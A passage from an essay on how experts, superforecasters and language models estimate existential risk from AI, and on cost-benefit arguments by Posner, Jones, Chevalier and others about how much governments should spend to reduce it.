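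In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI researchers' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their estimates of the risk were about 10 per cent, but Kauk points out that these are not independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data, including published surveys of experts.

The form of the question can matter even more than the choice of people. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Somebody who wants to say "very unlikely" may write 1 per cent on a percentage scale but 1 in 10 million when giving odds. One of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected, since most of the experts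 already had considered views and the superforecasters were more used to working with probabilities. But an effect a thousandth as strong would still change their answers a thousandfold.

There are also no past cases to check these figures against. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises this objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, arguing that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. The objection is stronger against some estimates than others. If humanity survives the next three years without regulation or a slowdown, that will be evidence against Williams's 70 per cent estimate, since he gave survival only a 30 per cent chance. Surviving the whole decade could still be only weak evidence against Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent".

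### Track records and unfamiliar dangers

Forecasters do have track records on smaller questions. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 of the tournament's questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

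The result removes the simplest reason for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates, that they were better at forecasting. Anyone who based a low estimate on slow progress also has a reason to raise it, though it is unclear by how much, because AI can improve faster than expected without becoming proportionately more dangerous. A good record over three years is also weak evidence of skill over eighty years, and none of these questions could test a forecast of extinction.

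In the tournament, people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and disease. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how dangerous people think the world is in general, rather than from what they know about machines. This makes it safer to compare one person's figures for two dangers than to compare an AI researcher's figure for AI with an epidemiologist's figure for pandemics.

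James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, thinks AI seems more frightening because it is unfamiliar. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he told Broad and Metz. People fear aeroplanes more than cars, for example, although cars are more dangerous. AI worries people because they do not understand it or feel in control of it.

Hammitt's explanation is plausible for the public, but less so for researchers who use AI every day and still give high estimates. We can tell that people misjudge the danger of flying because we can count the deaths. We have no such count for AI, so nobody can tell whether fear of it is too strong. Familiarity can also make people worry too little. They may have stopped worrying about nuclear weapons mainly because they have lived with them for eighty years.

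### Posner's sums

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on safety. They multiply the chance of a disaster by the loss it would cause and compare the result with the cost of preventing it. Posner reversed the calculation by dividing what the American government was already spending to prevent a disaster by the loss it would cause, to find how unlikely the disaster would have to be for that spending to be enough.

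In a talk described in Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, Posner gave the example of an asteroid strike that killed 1.5 billion people. At an average of $2 million a life, it would cost $3 quadrillion. Existing spending made sense only if the annual chance of such a strike was 1 in 769 million, which implies a budget of about $3.9 million. Astronomers put the chance at between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million, so the expected loss was $30 million to $60 million a year. The government was spending roughly a tenth of that.

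This calculation gives the most that a complete solution would be worth. A telescope that finds asteroids but cannot deflect them is worth less, so the right budget also depends on how much each dollar reduces the danger. The result is also only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. Posner mentioned an early estimate of a 1 in 500,000 chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth, and Reason criticized him for leaving out later calculations that put the chance far lower.

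Reason's main objection was that he counted too little of existing spending. For bioterrorism, he compared a loss of $1 quadrillion with a research budget of $2 billion, and ignored intelligence agencies, the armed forces and ordinary medical research. With these included, Reason guessed, America was already spending as much as a yearly risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 would justify. But that would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year on bioterrorism alone, and the upper figure is more than the whole American defence budget of the time. The objection is sound in principle, but its numbers are greatly exaggerated. Deciding which spending to count will be harder for AI, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product.

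### Jones's calculation for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same kind of reasoning to AI. He starts with the value that American government agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. Such figures reflect what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

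At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, that is more than 5 per cent of GDP a year. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. The calculation places no value on future generations.

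But no one is selling complete protection. Jones therefore built a model in which spending removes only part of the risk. In slightly simplified notation, the risk that remains is

*r(1 − m) + rm(1 − k)ⁿ*

Here *r* is the risk if nobody spends anything, *m* is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and *n* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The effectiveness of spending, *k*, is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In his main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, and both *m* and *k* are one half. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. This would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

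| Assumption | Lower value | Recommended spending | Higher value | Recommended spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over the decade | 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 2% | 23.2% of GDP |
| Share that money could remove | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Effectiveness of one year's GDP | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |

Recommended spending rises steadily with the risk and with the share of it that money could remove. Very effective research needs less money because it removes that share sooner, while research below a certain effectiveness is not worth funding at all. Jones finds that the best budget falls to zero if effectiveness or the removable share is only a fifth of its value in the main case, or if the risk is 0.1 per cent. He also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, in which the best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

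Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP seems inconsistent with the value of life he starts from. Over ten years, it would cost each American about $134,000 and reduce the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of its cost. The model probably mixes units. It treats a decade's income as one unit but measures the value of a life in single years of consumption, which makes life look ten times too valuable by comparison. If so, optimal spending in the corrected model is zero when the risk is 1 per cent, and reaches 15.8 per cent of GDP only when the risk is 10 per cent. The pattern in the table stays the same, but each result requires a risk ten times as high.

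Jones's simpler calculation is unaffected, and it is enough for a rough test of any budget. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would cost $8,500 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending would have to reduce each American's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points to be worth the money.

| Risk over the decade | Share of the risk the programme must remove |
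|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 8.5% |
| 0.1% | 85% |
| 0.05% | More than all of it |

The tournament's two groups would draw opposite conclusions from this. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the experts' 3 per cent is about 0.4 per cent a decade, so the programme would have to remove roughly a fifth of the risk to be worthwhile. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 0.05 per cent a decade, and no programme of that size could pay for itself. A smaller programme costing 0.01 per cent of GDP, or about $2.9 billion a year, would still be worthwhile on their figures if it removed 1.7 per cent of the risk.

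This test multiplies probability by effectiveness, so the two matter equally. A 10 per cent risk that nobody knows how to reduce justifies less spending than a 1 per cent risk that a known repair would halve. Researchers have surveyed thousands of people about how likely a disaster is, but nobody has good evidence of how much of the risk a billion dollars would remove. The first billion would probably achieve much more than the hundredth, because cheap precautions, such as limiting what AI agents can access, come first. Jones's model largely leaves this out, because in it each additional year of GDP spent removes the same proportion of the remaining removable risk.

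*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches the more dramatic result that even at a risk of about 1 per cent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year, for ever. It calls present underinvestment "colossal". But the calculation assumes that the payment removes the danger completely, so it shows how much guaranteed safety would be worth, not how much to give to researchers who may fail.

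### Whether anyone would pay

Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that Jones's benchmarks show how much people will pay. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) points out that Jones prices extinction as the sum of individual deaths. People may value the survival of humanity differently from the survival of each person in it. Frick would presumably value humanity's survival more, since he thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, while Shiller might value it less if worthy successors took our place.

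Chevalier tests the benchmark on asteroids, which can also kill across borders. The United States began serious work on deflecting them in 2015, and in 2022 it changed the path of a harmless one. She guesses that this work has halved the chance of a strike that would devastate the country, saving about 4,000 American lives on average over ten years. If the work cost $3 billion, which is a generous estimate, the government paid about $750,000 for each life saved, a tenth of the figure that Jones's method would suggest. Europe also spends far less than its own official values would justify, and most other countries spend almost nothing.

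Voters do not seem to be the obstacle to higher spending. Chevalier cites a 2023 poll in which only 9 per cent of Americans thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests people may find very small probabilities hard to judge, so they cannot tell whether the government is spending enough. This would be worse for AI, because its risk cannot be estimated from a count, as astronomers can do with asteroids. Low spending in the past may therefore be a mistake, so it is weak evidence that survival is worth less than Jones assumes. It is good evidence, though, that a government will not soon spend several per cent of GDP on a danger its voters have never seen.

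Countries also have a reason to let others pay. When a government buys vaccines, it can give them to its own citizens first, but if one country's research prevents extinction, everybody survives, including people in countries that paid nothing. With AI, unlike with asteroids, a country can also profit from ignoring the danger. Chevalier fears that if a rich country restricts its own AI companies, a poorer one might take greater risks to catch up, which would be worse than paying nothing.

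The same money could instead go to charities, some of which can save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, one two-thousandth of the official American value of a life. At that price, spending $2.9 billion a year for ten years could save nearly six million people, if the charities could use that much money as effectively. An AI safety programme would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to save as many people on average. For someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent over the decade, this means removing 7 per cent of it, which may be possible. If the risk is 0.05 per cent, the superforecasters' figure, even removing all of it would save fewer people now alive than the charities would, so the case for the programme would have to rest on people not yet born.
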